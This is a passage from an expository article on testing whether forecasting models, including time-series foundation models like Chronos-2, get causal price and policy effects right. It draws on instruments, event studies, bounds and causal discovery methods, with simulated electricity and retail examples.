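A retail test by Hong and colleagues gives independent but mixed evidence. They simulated weekly sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores, using a simulation calibrated to real store records, and made two versions of each dataset. In the confounded version, the retailer discounts more deeply when hidden demand is high, while in the unconfounded version, discounts don't depend on hidden demand. They then changed prices by 10 percent and scored each model's predicted percentage change in sales. Predicting no change gives an error of 0.144 on the confounded data and 0.168 on the unconfounded data.

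| Model | Error in the price effect, confounded data | Error in the price effect, unconfounded data |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.094 | 0.052 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.077 | 0.054 |
| CCPFN | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.083 | 0.097 |

TabPFN and TabICLv2, two foundation models for tabular data, do clearly worse under confounding, as Bai's argument predicts. Chronos-2 does slightly better, possibly because of the kind of cancellation just described. Confounding exaggerates the price effect in this market, and Chronos-2 tends to understate effects. The scores can't confirm this explanation because they measure only the size of the errors, not their direction. CCPFN was pretrained specifically to estimate causal effects, on data in which the inputs include every confounder, but it does no better overall than the forecasting models.

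Hong and colleagues also gave several of the models more data. Under confounding, the sales forecasts generally improved, while the errors in the estimated price effect stayed the same or grew. Without confounding, the forecasts and the price-effect estimates both generally improved.

### Retraining the forecaster

If the training data cause the problem, different training data might fix it. Bai first tried changes that didn't require retraining. Adding eight example series from randomized systems to the forecaster's inputs reduced the gap by 22 percent when the forecaster had past temperatures, but increased it by 20 percent when the forecaster had future temperatures. Marking the promotion as an intervention did almost nothing.

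Retraining Chronos-2 on 3,000 simulated series with randomized promotions worked much better, and took less than ten minutes on a laptop. Promotions in such series carry no information about the temperature, so a forecaster gains no accuracy by guessing one from the other. The retraining also made forecasts on ordinary series less accurate. On 200 hourly series without covariates, Bai found that error increased by 47 percent on average. The median increase was 10 percent, so a minority of series had much larger increases.

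Mixing in artificial series like those the Chronos models were originally trained on cut the average increase to 10 percent. Apparently the forecaster had been losing what it had learned from such series. Bai then also limited the retraining to a small set of added weights, and this version met the preregistered target of reducing the gap by at least 50 percent with at most a 5 percent loss in forecast accuracy.

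| | Original Chronos-2 | Full retraining | Restricted retraining with added series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in gap, past temperatures | – | 76% | 52% |
| Reduction in gap, future temperatures | – | 88% | 61% |
| Increase in forecast error, average | – | 47% | 1.4% |
| Increase in forecast error, median | – | 10% | 2.9% |
| Reported effect when the true effect is 0 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Difference recovered in matched pairs | 75% | 48% | 61% |
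| Share of true effect, wind tunnel | 0.33–0.47 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Share of true effect, light tunnel | 0.56–0.84 | 1.64–2.09 | 1.15–1.52 |

Bai reached the target after comparing about twenty variants on the same 200 series. An early programming error had also understated the costs, and the successful variants came after it was fixed. All three training runs of the restricted version met the target, so a single lucky run doesn't explain the result, but new series would be a better test.

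The lower rows are less encouraging than the target suggests. The restricted version still gives an effect of 0.41 when the true effect is zero, almost the same as the 0.42 from least squares. Retraining removed the excess over an ordinary regression but not the regression's own confounding. Both versions recover less of the difference in the matched pairs than the original did. In the light tunnel, retraining turned a response that was too weak into one that is too strong, by a factor of about two after full retraining. No variant gave the right strength on both machines, so a company couldn't correct the result with a fixed multiplier.

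The repair is also weakest when the effect and the confounding have opposite signs, as in the planner's electricity market, where a higher price lowers consumption but hot weather raises both. When the true effect is −1 and the model is given past temperatures, the original Chronos-2's forecasts imply an effect of −0.80 after randomized histories and −0.42 after confounded ones. Restricted retraining moves these estimates to −0.95 and −0.55. Both are closer to the true effect, but the gap between them grows slightly, from 0.38 to about 0.40. A planner with confounded records would still see little more than half of the true effect.

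## Can an audit work with only part of the causal structure known?

Bai could tell a right effect from a wrong one because the equations of the simulated systems, or the physics of the test rigs, were known. The electricity planner doesn't know her market that well, but many econometric methods don't need a complete causal graph. With these methods, she can check whether her forecaster responds correctly to price if she has one source of price changes that is unrelated to demand, and a good reason to believe it is unrelated.

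### An outside push on the price

In the planner's market, the price is $X = u + v$ and consumption is $Y = -0.5X + u$, where $u$ is the unrecorded weather and $v$ is the cost of fuel. Suppose part of $v$ comes from interruptions at a gas terminal, which the planner does record. Call this part $w$ and give it a variance of 0.5. It raises the price one for one, so its covariance with the price is 0.5. It affects consumption only through the price, so its covariance with consumption is $-0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.25$. The ratio gives the effect of price:

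$$\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,w)}{\text{Cov}(X,w)} = \frac{-0.25}{0.5} = -0.5.$$

She gets the right answer without observing $u$. She doesn't need to know how many confounders there are, what they are, or what else affects the cost of fuel.

Her records can confirm that interruptions move the price, but not that $w$ meets the other two conditions for an instrument. Suppose the government reacts to interruptions by asking people to save electricity, which lowers consumption by 0.2 for each unit of $w$. The ratio is then −0.7, because it credits the price with the effect of the appeal. Or suppose the terminal fails more often in hot weather. The ratio becomes

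$$-0.5 + \frac{\text{Cov}(u,w)}{\text{Cov}(X,w)}.$$

If the covariance of $u$ and $w$ is 0.05, then $\text{Cov}(X,w)$ is 0.55 and the ratio is −0.41, which is still useful. But when an instrument barely moves the price, even small errors in the other assumptions can badly distort the estimate. If the variance of $w$ were only 0.05, the same covariance would give a ratio of 0, as wrong as the ordinary regression.

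### Oil prices on the day of an OPEC announcement

For the oil market, *The macroeconomic effects of oil supply news* (Känzig, 2020) takes its instrument from announcements by OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries that produces about 44 percent of the world's crude oil. OPEC considers the world economy when it sets production, so its decisions are related to demand. But traders already know the state of the economy when OPEC meets, so the change in the price of oil futures (contracts for later delivery) from the last trading day before an announcement to the day of the announcement should reflect only the news about supply. In December 2006, for example, OPEC announced a cut of 500,000 barrels a day and the price rose by about 2 percent.

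Känzig calculates this surprise for 119 announcements from 1983 to 2017, sums the surprises by month, and uses the totals as an instrument for unexpected oil price movements in a six-series VAR. This applies the planner's ratio to the VAR's forecast errors. Separating all the causes in this VAR would take 15 further assumptions, by the count given earlier, but Känzig identifies only the effects of oil supply news and leaves the other five shocks mixed together. News that raises the oil price by 10 percent lowers world industrial production by up to 0.6 percent and US industrial production by up to 1 percent, and raises US consumer prices by up to 0.4 percent.

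Critics have questioned each of the conditions. Kilian (2023), in *How to Construct Monthly VAR Proxies Based on Daily Futures Market Surprises*, objects to the early data. Trading in long-dated futures was so thin that the recorded 12-month price stayed at $30.66 from April to September 1984, so an announcement in that period counts as no surprise. Känzig reports a robust F-statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength, of 10.55, just above the usual minimum of 10. Kilian finds that it drops to 6.92 without the data from before April 1989. Kilian also argues that adding up the surprises by month is a mistake, because a price jump on the last day of a month hardly affects that month's average price. Correcting this makes the instrument strong again in Känzig's model, but not in the oil-market model Kilian prefers.

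A more serious objection is that the announcements also carry news about demand. Degasperi (2023), in *Identification of Expectational Shocks in the Oil Market using OPEC Announcements*, finds that world industrial production rises for at least six months after a supposed cut in expected supply, which makes little sense. Degasperi separates the two kinds of news with a sign restriction. Bad news about supply should raise oil prices and lower share prices, while good news about demand should raise both. If the instrument includes only the days when oil and share prices moved in opposite directions, world industrial production falls by about 0.1 percent for each 1 percent increase in the oil price.

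Mori and Peersman (2024) offer a different diagnosis in *Estimating the Macroeconomic Effects of Oil Supply News*. Financial data from before the announcements, particularly an index of expected stock market volatility, help predict the surprises, so the instrument partly reflects earlier shocks that the VAR leaves out. When they add that index, share prices and an interest rate to the VAR, the estimated fall in world production a year after news that raises the oil price by 10 percent grows from 0.09 percent to 0.60 percent. The initial rise in production disappears, and the peak effect on US consumer prices is halved.

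An auditor could still use these results, though some more than others. Both Kilian's corrections and those of Mori and Peersman leave some increase in US consumer prices, so a forecaster that predicts lower inflation after bad news about oil supply probably has the direction wrong. The estimated effect on world production after a year differs by a factor of more than six between two versions of the same model, so an auditor would be unwise to fail a forecaster for missing either figure.

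### Using an event instead

A policy that starts on a known date can also provide outside variation. The simplest method, intervention analysis, fits a model of the form

$$y_t = n_t + \omega s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, and $n_t$ is what a time-series model would predict from the series' own past, plus noise. The estimate of $\omega$ is the effect of the event, provided that nothing else shifted the series at the same time. The analyst doesn't need to know what normally drives $y_t$.

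Since something else usually does change, most studies add comparison series. *Counterfactual Analysis with Artificial Controls* (Medeiros and Masini, 2021) describes the common procedure. Analysts fit a model that predicts the outcome from the comparison series, using only data from before the event. They then put the actual post-event values of those series into the model to estimate what the outcome would have been without the event, and subtract that estimate from the actual outcome.

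A synthetic control predicts an outcome as a weighted average of the outcomes in places or sectors that the event did not affect, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Suppose that before a price rise, consumption in the planner's city closely followed 0.6 times consumption in city A plus 0.4 times consumption in city B. After the price rise, A uses 100 units, B uses 110 and her own city uses 101. The synthetic city uses 104, so the estimated effect is −3. But if the price rise caused a factory to move to city B, and the factory accounts for 5 of B's 110 units, the correct comparison is 102 and the effect is only −1. Medeiros and Masini's key assumption is that the event does not affect the comparison series.

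A Bayesian structural time series model replaces the fixed weights with a regression and a level that can drift:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \beta' x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t.$$

Here $x_t$ holds the comparison series, $\mu_t$ is the drifting level, and $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are noise. The model produces many paths the outcome could have taken without the event, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimated effect is. The spread accounts for noise and uncertainty in the coefficients, but not for the possibility that the event changed $x_t$.

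### Europe's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations and large factories to hold a permit for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) reports that the emissions it covers fell by 50 percent between 2005 and 2024, while other EU emissions fell by 17 percent. The scheme doesn't account for the whole difference, because factories also faced the financial crisis and competition from China. The scheme's second phase began in 2008, the year of the crisis.

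Eslahi, Creti and Sanin (2025), in *Mission Accomplished?*, apply a Bayesian structural time series model to monthly power-sector emissions in 24 countries. They predict emissions from electricity demand, temperature, world fuel prices, wind and solar conditions, and an index of overlapping climate policies. They do not use sectors outside the scheme as a comparison because other EU rules have targeted most of those sectors since 2008. They find statistically significant reductions in the scheme's second and third phases but not in the first.

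This design requires that the scheme had no effect on the predictors, which is easy to accept for temperature but harder for electricity demand. If carbon permits made electricity more expensive and customers used less of it, the model treats the lower demand as if it would have happened anyway, so the estimate leaves out that part of the effect.

Bogachev and Venmans compare factories instead. The scheme covers combustion plants above 20 megawatts, so they match plants inside it with plants of similar emissions outside it in the same country, using data from the UK, France, the Netherlands and Norway. They assume both groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. They also summarize the results of other designs, including those in rows one, three and four of this table.

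| Comparison | Emissions studied | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors such as demand and weather | Power sector | 19% in 2013–2020 |
| Similar plants outside the scheme | Mostly smaller industrial plants in four countries | 12% in 2008–2012, 18% in 2013–2020, 41% in 2021–2023 |
| Synthetic control from other EU sectors | All sectors in the scheme | 10% on average in 2005–2016 |
| Weighted average of seven countries outside Europe | Industrial emissions | 15.4% on average, about 35% by 2020 |

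All four designs show a reduction, but the estimates are not interchangeable. The comparison with other countries measures the scheme's effect relative to those countries' climate policies. The comparison between plants has a similar problem after 2015, because national governments increasingly regulated the plants outside the scheme. If those rules worked, 41 percent understates the reduction relative to no policy at all. An auditor therefore has to ask the forecaster for the effect that the reference study estimates, measured against the same alternative to the policy.

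### A tax on every power station

In 2013 the UK added its own carbon tax on all fossil-fuel power stations, so there was no untaxed group within the country. Gas prices also fell by nearly half between 2013 and 2016, while EU pollution rules pushed coal plants to close and demand for electricity from fossil fuels declined. A simple before-and-after comparison would have included the effects of these changes in its estimate of the tax's effect.

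Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2019), in *How Effective Was the UK Carbon Tax?*, avoid the problem with a small amount of economic theory. A power station's owner cares about the total cost of burning coal or gas, whether the money goes to a fuel supplier or to the government. Past changes in fuel prices therefore show how plants would respond to a tax. Abrell and colleagues train a machine-learning model to predict each plant's hourly output from demand, temperature, available capacity and the ratio of coal to gas costs, including carbon charges. They then run the model with and without the tax and use the difference in predicted output to estimate the tax's effect.

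An auditor applies the same two-run procedure to a forecaster, and in both cases errors common to the two predictions cancel. Abrell and colleagues estimate that the tax lowered emissions by 6.2 percent between 2013 and 2016, mostly by shifting production from coal to gas, at an average cost of about €18 per ton.

The analysis needs a short list of assumptions about the electricity market instead of a complete causal graph of the British economy. Other changes may coincide with the tax if the model includes them, but the tax must not have caused them. For example, if the tax hastened the closure of some coal plants, the estimate misses that effect, because the runs with and without the tax use the same plant capacity. The model's errors must also be the same in both runs, and the records must contain conditions similar to those in each. Fuel prices depend largely on international markets,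 so they are a better source of outside variation than prices a company sets in response to its own customers.

*Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation* (Leroutier, 2021) evaluates the same tax. Abrell and colleagues describe its method as a synthetic control that combines the power sectors of other European countries. Such a comparison can account for the fall in gas prices without modelling it, as long as the fall had a similar effect in those countries.

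Abrell and colleagues also find that a higher tax doesn't always cut emissions more, because the effect depends on how close coal and gas prices are. The 6.2 percent is therefore a fair reference for a forecaster's response to the UK tax in those years, but not to carbon taxes in general.

### When the answer is a range

Sometimes the planner has no instrument and no suitable event. Suppose she will assume only that a higher price does not raise consumption. The three markets that fitted her records earlier, with effects of 0, −0.5 and −1, are all still possible. A forecaster that answers +0.3 is wrong in all three, so she can fail it without knowing which market she is in. But she can't fail one that answers 0, because that is correct in one of the three markets, even though the true effect in hers is −0.5.

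If she also has an outside limit on the size of the effect, such as knowing that it is no stronger than −1, she can calculate how wrong each answer might be.

| Forecaster's answer | Smallest possible error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The table contains no evidence that −0.5 is more likely than 0. A cautious planner might still prefer the last forecaster, but only because its answer is in the middle of the range.

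Knowing the direction of the confounding can narrow the range much further. Hot weather raises both price and consumption, which pushes the slope of an ordinary regression upwards, so the true effect cannot be above that slope. In the planner's market the slope is 0, so this limit adds nothing to her original assumption. If another town had the same kind of confounding and its records gave a slope of −0.2, the effect there would be −0.2 or lower, and a forecaster that answered 0 would fail. In the earlier retail example, where the confounding goes the other way, the effect must lie between the fitted slope and 0.

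### A direct test on supermarket sales

Hong and colleagues apply a sign restriction of this kind in the supermarket test mentioned earlier. The data are weekly sales of 60 snack crackers and 60 breakfast cereals in about 80 stores of Dominick's, an American chain. Each model forecasts 16 unseen weeks, first at the actual prices and then with some prices 10 percent higher. The table shows the forecast error as a share of total sales, and how often the model predicts lower sales when the price goes up. LightGBM is a standard method that combines decision trees. Double machine learning, an econometric method, uses similar trees to remove the influence of other variables, then estimates the effect of price from what remains. Here it also uses instruments.

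| Model | Forecast error, crackers | Correct sign, crackers | Forecast error, cereals | Correct sign, cereals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.368 | 83% | 0.499 | 94% |
| TabPFN | 0.383 | 84% | 0.380 | 79% |
| TabICLv2 | 0.437 | 85% | 0.413 | 89% |
| TabFM | 0.484 | 84% | 0.494 | 87% |
| LightGBM | 0.389 | 92% | 0.367 | 84% |
| Double machine learning | 0.463 | 100% | 0.442 | 100% |

Forecast accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model gets the sign of the price effect right. Chronos-2 has the best forecasts for crackers but gets the sign wrong in about one case in six. For cereals, it has the worst forecasts but gets the sign right more often than any other model without instruments.

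The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because double machine learning estimates a single set of price effects for all products, so one correct sign is enough to get every case right. The confounding that Hong and colleagues emphasize doesn't easily explain the other models' wrong signs, which are positive, because it makes the price effect look too negative. Some other confounder may be responsible, or the models may simply respond erratically to small price changes.

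To measure the size of the errors, Hong and colleagues turn to their simulated stores, where they know the true effects. In a simple version of such a market, let $\beta$ be the true effect of price on sales, with both in logarithms, $\xi$ the hidden demand, and $\delta$ the strength of the retailer's reaction to it. A model fitted to the records learns

$$\beta - \delta\,\frac{\text{Var}(\xi)}{\text{Var}(\log p)},$$

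where $p$ is the price. The amount of data does not appear in this formula. This explains why more data did not improve the estimated price effects under confounding, even though the largest sample contained 102,340 store-weeks, about a thousand times as many as the smallest.

The simulation also includes two valid instruments, the product's cost to the chain and a random number that sets the depth of each promotion. Hong and colleagues added either the raw instruments or residuals to the models' inputs. The residuals are the part of the price that a regression on the instruments and other inputs does not explain. The table shows errors in the estimated price effect under confounding. Predicting no effect gives an error of 0.144.

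| Model | No instruments | Residuals | Raw instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.153 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.179 |
| TabPFN | 0.094 | 0.052 | 0.193 |
| TabFM | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.123 |
| CCPFN | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.128 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.088 |

Double machine learning uses the instruments directly and has an error of 0.046. TabPFN's error nearly halves with the residuals and doubles with the raw instruments.

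### Why the same information helps and harms

The planner's market explains this odd result. Her instrument is $w$, and the part of the price that it doesn't explain is $r = X - w$. This residual contains the weather, with variance 1, and the rest of the fuel cost, with variance 0.5. The best guess of the weather is therefore $r/1.5$, or about $0.67r$. If the forecaster receives the price and the residual, its best forecast is

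$$-0.5X + 0.67r.$$

If it receives the price and the raw instrument, we substitute $X - w$ for $r$ and get

$$0.17X - 0.67w.$$

These are the same forecast written in two ways, with an error variance of 0.33, compared with 0.5 when the forecaster sees only the price. But they give different answers when somebody raises the price and leaves the other input unchanged. With the residual fixed, the forecast correctly falls by 0.5 for each unit of price, but with the instrument fixed, it rises by 0.17. It rises because the forecaster uses a higher price without a supply interruption as a sign of hot weather, which it usually is in the records.

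Adding the raw instrument therefore improved the forecast but moved the price effect from 0 to +0.17, further from the truth. Hong and colleagues find the same pattern in their tabular models and warn that someone comparing forecast errors would choose the raw instruments over none. Comparing all three forms would be less misleading, because the residuals also give the lowest average forecast error for LightGBM, TabPFN and CCPFN, although some of the differences are small.

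Chronos-2 hardly benefits from either form, so a correct instrument does not guarantee that a forecaster will use it properly. The repair also needs causal knowledge from outside the forecaster, because someone has to know that the chain's costs are an instrument and that, say, a competitor's advertising is not. Hong and colleagues know this because they built the simulation.

### Scoring against an uncertain reference

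An estimated reference effect has an error of its own. Let $m$ be the forecaster's average response over many histories and $r^*$ the reference effect, with standard errors $s_m$ and $s_r$. A single response may be exact, but its average still depends on which histories the auditor happened to choose. If the two errors are independent, a 95 percent interval for the discrepancy is

$$(m - r^*) \pm 1.96\sqrt{s_m^2 + s_r^2}.$$

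If both numbers come from the same records, their errors may be related. The auditor can then resample the records in blocks of several weeks, recalculate both numbers each time, and use the spread of the differences to estimate the uncertainty in the original difference.

The auditor also needs to set a tolerance based on the decision at hand. Suppose the planner can accept an error of 0.2. A forecaster passes if the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and fails if all of it lies outside that range. Otherwise, the evidence is insufficient. With 400 independent days of records, her instrument gives a reference effect of −0.5 with a standard error of about 0.07. The table uses an assumed standard error of 0.03 for the forecaster.

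| Forecaster's response | Standard error of the reference | Interval for the discrepancy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.48 | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.17 | Pass |
| −0.30 | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.35 | Undecided |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.35 to 0.65 | Fail |
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.29 to 1.29 | Undecided |

The last row shows why "not significantly different from the reference" should not count as a pass. Otherwise, the easiest way to get a forecaster through an audit would be to use a very imprecise reference.

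When an instrument is weak, the usual standard errors are unreliable. Kilian therefore uses intervals based on the Anderson–Rubin test, which an auditor can apply directly to a forecaster. The auditor subtracts $mX$ from consumption, where $m$ is the forecaster's answer, and checks whether the remainder is correlated with the instrument. If $m$ is the true effect, only the influence of the weather is left, and the correlation should be zero. If the forecaster answers 0, the remainder is consumption itself, whose correlation with $w$ is −0.5, which would be hard to miss in 400 days of data. With a weak instrument, the test rightly rejects few answers.

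In the simulated stores, recorded prices end in 9 cents, but the simulated shoppers respond to the exact price, so even a model that used the true demand would have an error of 0.042. Double machine learning's error of 0.046 is therefore nearly as low as the test allows.

These intervals don't account for the chance that the instrument is invalid. The planner can check how badly her assumption would have to fail for the forecaster to be right. For the forecaster's answer of 0 to be correct, her supply interruptions would need a correlation of −0.5 with the hidden influences on demand, so they would have to occur mostly when demand was already low. She can reasonably dismiss that possibility if the interruptions come from equipment failures abroad, but not if the terminal's operator schedules maintenance for mild weeks.

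## What breaks when the causal graph must be learned from data?

Suppose the gas terminal closes and the planner loses her instrument. She has no experiment or policy change to study, and her colleagues disagree about which series affect which. She has only years of records on dozens of series. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a causal graph from such records. With the right graph, she could estimate a reference effect and audit her forecaster as before.

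### Coming first is not causing

Clive Granger proposed the oldest of these methods in 1969. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what the remaining records provide. The planner can test this by forecasting consumption with and without past prices and comparing the errors.

Causes precede their effects, so this is a sensible start. But a series can also come first because it reacts faster to something else. Suppose traders respond to hot weather on the day it arrives, while buildings take a day to warm up:

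$$X_t = u_t + v_t, \qquad Y_t = u_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $u$ is the weather, $v$ the cost of fuel and $e$ everything else that affects consumption, all independent with variance 1. The price has no effect on consumption. Knowing yesterday's price still reduces the error variance of the consumption forecast from 2 to 1.5, because the price reflects yesterday's heat, and the best forecast is $0.5X_{t-1}$. An auditor who used the slope of 0.5 as the reference effect would fail a forecaster who correctly answered 0.

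The test can also miss a real effect. In the original electricity market, customers respond to the price on the same day, and nothing carries over to the next day. Past prices therefore don't help with forecasting, so the test finds no link even though the effect is −0.5.

In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) ran a Granger test and seven other discovery methods on simulated systems of four to eight series. On the basic linear systems, the Granger test found 65 percent of the real links, but two thirds of the links it reported did not exist. Ferdous and Gani attribute the false links to the fact that the test does not separate direct effects from indirect ones.

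Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge (2026), in *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series*, apply a neural version of the idea to records of democracy in many countries, then trace impulse responses and counterfactuals through the learned graph. They concede that the graph shows predictive dependencies rather than identified causal effects, so they treat it as a hypothesis and judge it partly by whether the resulting responses are stable and plausible. Stability is a weak test, because the electricity forecaster with slope 0 gives perfectly stable responses that are wrong.

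### Deleting links with independence tests

Constraint-based methods start with a link between every pair of variables, then delete the link between any two whose correlation disappears when other variables are held fixed. For example, if fuel cost affects consumption only through the price, fuel cost and consumption are correlated overall but not among days with the same price, so the method deletes the direct link between them.

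Runge (2020), in *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets*, adapts this idea to time series in a method called PCMCI+:

1. For each series, list the past values of every series as possible causes. Test each one while holding the strongest other candidates fixed, and drop those that no longer matter.
2. Add links between all series on the same day. Test every remaining link again, holding other same-day series fixed along with the surviving past causes of both ends.
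3. Draw the arrows. Links from the past to the present follow time. For same-day links, look for patterns that only one direction can produce, and leave the rest without a direction.

The second step controls for the past of both series, since two persistent series can look related simply because each resembles its own past. In Runge's simulations, this produced fewer false links than an older method and found far more of the real same-day links.

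Runge proves that PCMCI+ finds the correct links, given perfect independence tests and several further assumptions. One of these, faithfulness, rules out effects that cancel each other exactly. The electricity market violates it because the direct effect of price on consumption offsets the influence of the weather, leaving the two uncorrelated even if the planner records the weather. PCMCI+ deletes the link between price and consumption at its first same-day test. The weather is still correlated with both, and the only arrows that fit this pattern run from price and consumption to the weather.

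The planner would notice that electricity prices don't cause heatwaves, and she could forbid such arrows in advance. With less familiar series, she might miss the mistake. Exact cancellation is rare, but near-cancellation can cause the same error in a short record, where a test can't distinguish a small correlation from zero.

### Learning the graph by optimization

Differentiable methods turn the search into a single fitting problem. A well-known one, DYNOTEARS, predicts the list of series $z_t$ from same-day values and past values,

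$$z_t \approx Wz_t + \sum_k A_k z_{t-k},$$

and chooses the weights in $W$ and $A_k$ to minimize the squared error plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The nonzero weights are the links. Without a further condition, the same-day links could form a loop, so the method also requires

$$\text{tr}\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) = n,$$

where $n$ is the number of series and $W \circ W$ squares each weight. The left side counts the loops, weighted by strength, and equals $n$ only if there are none. Because it changes smoothly with the weights, ordinary optimization software can handle it.

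In Ferdous and Gani's linear simulations, DYNOTEARS scored 0.99 out of 1. The score combines the share of real links the method finds with the share of reported links that are real. When they rescaled every series to the same variance, the score fell to 0.82. In the original simulations, variance builds up along each causal chain, so effects tend to vary more than their causes. A crude method that sorts same-day series by variance and then runs regressions scored 0.93 before the rescaling and 0.81 after it, against 0.79 for a random order. With a method this sensitive to variance, the planner's graph can change if she records consumption in kilowatts instead of megawatts, even though the choice of unit shouldn't matter.

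Ferdous and Gani state that in linear systems with normally distributed influences and no hidden common causes, the data identify the links from past to present, but some same-day arrows could still point either way. When the influences are not normally distributed, the data can determine the remaining directions.

| Assumption | Who needs it | How the electricity market could break it |
|---|---|---|
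| No hidden common causes | Both methods | Nobody records the weather |
| A stable graph | Both methods | A new tariff exposes customers to hourly prices halfway through the record |
| Sampling fast enough to show the order of events | Both methods | Customers react to the price within an hour and traders react to customers an hour later, but the records are daily |
| Accurate measurement | Both methods | Some meters report estimates |
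| No cancelling effects | PCMCI+ | Price and weather offset each other |
| Linear effects | DYNOTEARS | Customers ignore small price changes |

The daily records in the third row show a loop between price and consumption within the same day, which neither method allows.

### How often discovery gets it right

*CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven causal discovery methods on simulated systems with added complications such as hidden common causes, measurement error and missing data. No method does best in every case, though the best is usually a neural network. None of the eleven explicitly allows for hidden common causes or for systems that change over time. In the linear simulations, all of them get markedly worse when the series have a trend and a seasonal cycle, as electricity data almost always do.

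Real data rarely come with a known causal graph. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) builds a substitute from the filings of 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. Three annotators judged, without looking at the data, whether each of 71 types of corporate action directly affects each of 11 financial items. Excluding uncertain pairs left 222 direct and 429 not-direct pairs.

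Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a direct pair above a not-direct one, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The first column compares different financial items for the same action. The second compares different actions for the same item, so a method gains nothing by favoring items that respond to almost everything.

| Method | Same action | Same financial item |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.643 |
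| LiNGAM, which uses non-normal noise | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Granger test in a VAR | 0.620 | 0.579 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.501 |

None of the discovery methods beats simple correlation, even though Jonnalagedda and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the best settings for each. They also tried SVAR-RFCI, which allows for hidden common causes, but its graphs never included an arrow from an action to an item that the annotators had marked as a direct effect. The researchers attribute this to the limits they had to set to keep the computation feasible.

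Better algorithms would solve only part of the problem. Of the 222 direct pairs, 132 involve actions too rare for a reliable test of a small effect. Supplying the annotators' own graph did not help either. For items such as revenue and profit, controlling for every possible cause it lists lowered a simple test's score from 0.647 to 0.533. Most associations that should have vanished remained, perhaps because the graph is missing common causes. The annotators may also have made mistakes, since their labels are judgements about accounting, not experimental results.

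### A question about one past day

Questions about a single episode need more than a graph, as the earlier calculation for a day with a price of 2 showed. *CEPAE* (Garriga, Sanz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same procedure to whole series, inferring the chance events from what happened and reusing them. In one simulated example, a series drops because of an event and later drops again for an unrelated reason. The second drop would have happened even without the event. A forecast based only on earlier data misses it, but the paper's method largely reproduces it.

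Even a perfect experiment may not determine how the chance influences at different prices are related. Suppose the planner draws lots every day to set the price either at its usual level or 2 units higher. Consumption is $u_0$ at the usual price and $-1 + u_2$ at the higher one, where $u_0$ and $u_2$ are chance influences, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The experiment shows that the higher price lowers consumption by 1 on average, and it shows the full distribution of consumption at each price, but it cannot show $\rho$ because no day has both prices.

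On one day with the usual price, consumption was 1.5. At the higher price it would have been $-1 + 1.5\rho$ on average.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Average effect of the higher price | Expected consumption that day at the higher price | Share of days on which the higher price would lower consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 76% |
| −1 | −1 | −2.5 | 69% |

With a correlation of 1, a hot day adds the same amount to consumption at either price, as in the equation $Y = -0.5X + u$. A correlation of −1 is more unusual. It could come from a factory that draws more power on busy days when prices are low, but runs its own generators and sells the surplus on busy days when prices are high. All three markets have the same causal graph, and no experiment on the price can distinguish them.

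An auditor who wants to score a forecaster's answer about that day must therefore assume a mechanism. Garriga and colleagues acknowledge that the true chance influences are not identifiable in general. Their model infers a stand-in for these influences that is meant to be independent of the event and the earlier data.

### DoFlow and a promised energy model

*DoFlow* (Wu, Xie and Qiu, 2025) provides a working method for both interventions and counterfactuals. For each series, a neural network learns a reversible translation between the observed value and a normally distributed random number, given the past of that series and of its direct causes. To forecast an intervention, DoFlow draws new random numbers. For a counterfactual, it translates the observed values into random numbers, changes the input, and translates the same random numbers back into values.

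On simulated systems with a tree-shaped graph and additive noise, DoFlow's error is 0.54 for interventions, compared with 0.74 for the best of six adapted forecasters. Its error for counterfactuals is lower, at 0.11, because it takes the actual episode as input, which removes the need to guess the chance events.

These results depend on a correct graph, which the user must supply. DoFlow also assumes no hidden common causes and no effects within a single time step, so daily data would be too coarse if customers respond to the price on the same day. The proof that it recovers the true counterfactual requires each outcome to always rise or always fall as its random noise term increases. If the direction is the same at every price, this assumption sets $\rho$ to 1 in the planner's experiment.

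Wu and colleagues apply DoFlow to a hydropower plant and take the causal graph from its physical layout, in which water drives a turbine and the turbine drives a generator. Few companies could draw such a graph of their customers. Wu and colleagues score the counterfactuals only on simulated data, because each real episode happens only once. They suggest combining DoFlow with causal discovery when the graph is unknown, but any mistakes in the learned graph would carry over into the forecasts.

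*Causal Regime Detection in Energy Markets* (Thumm, 2025) proposes a combination of this kind for electricity prices. The model would learn a graph of weather, generation, demand and prices that can change from one date to the next. It would then estimate, for example, what prices would be with 30 percent more wind power. The abstract mentions an application to real price data, and the conclusion mentions competitive forecasts, but the paper reports no quantitative results and leaves empirical validation to future work.

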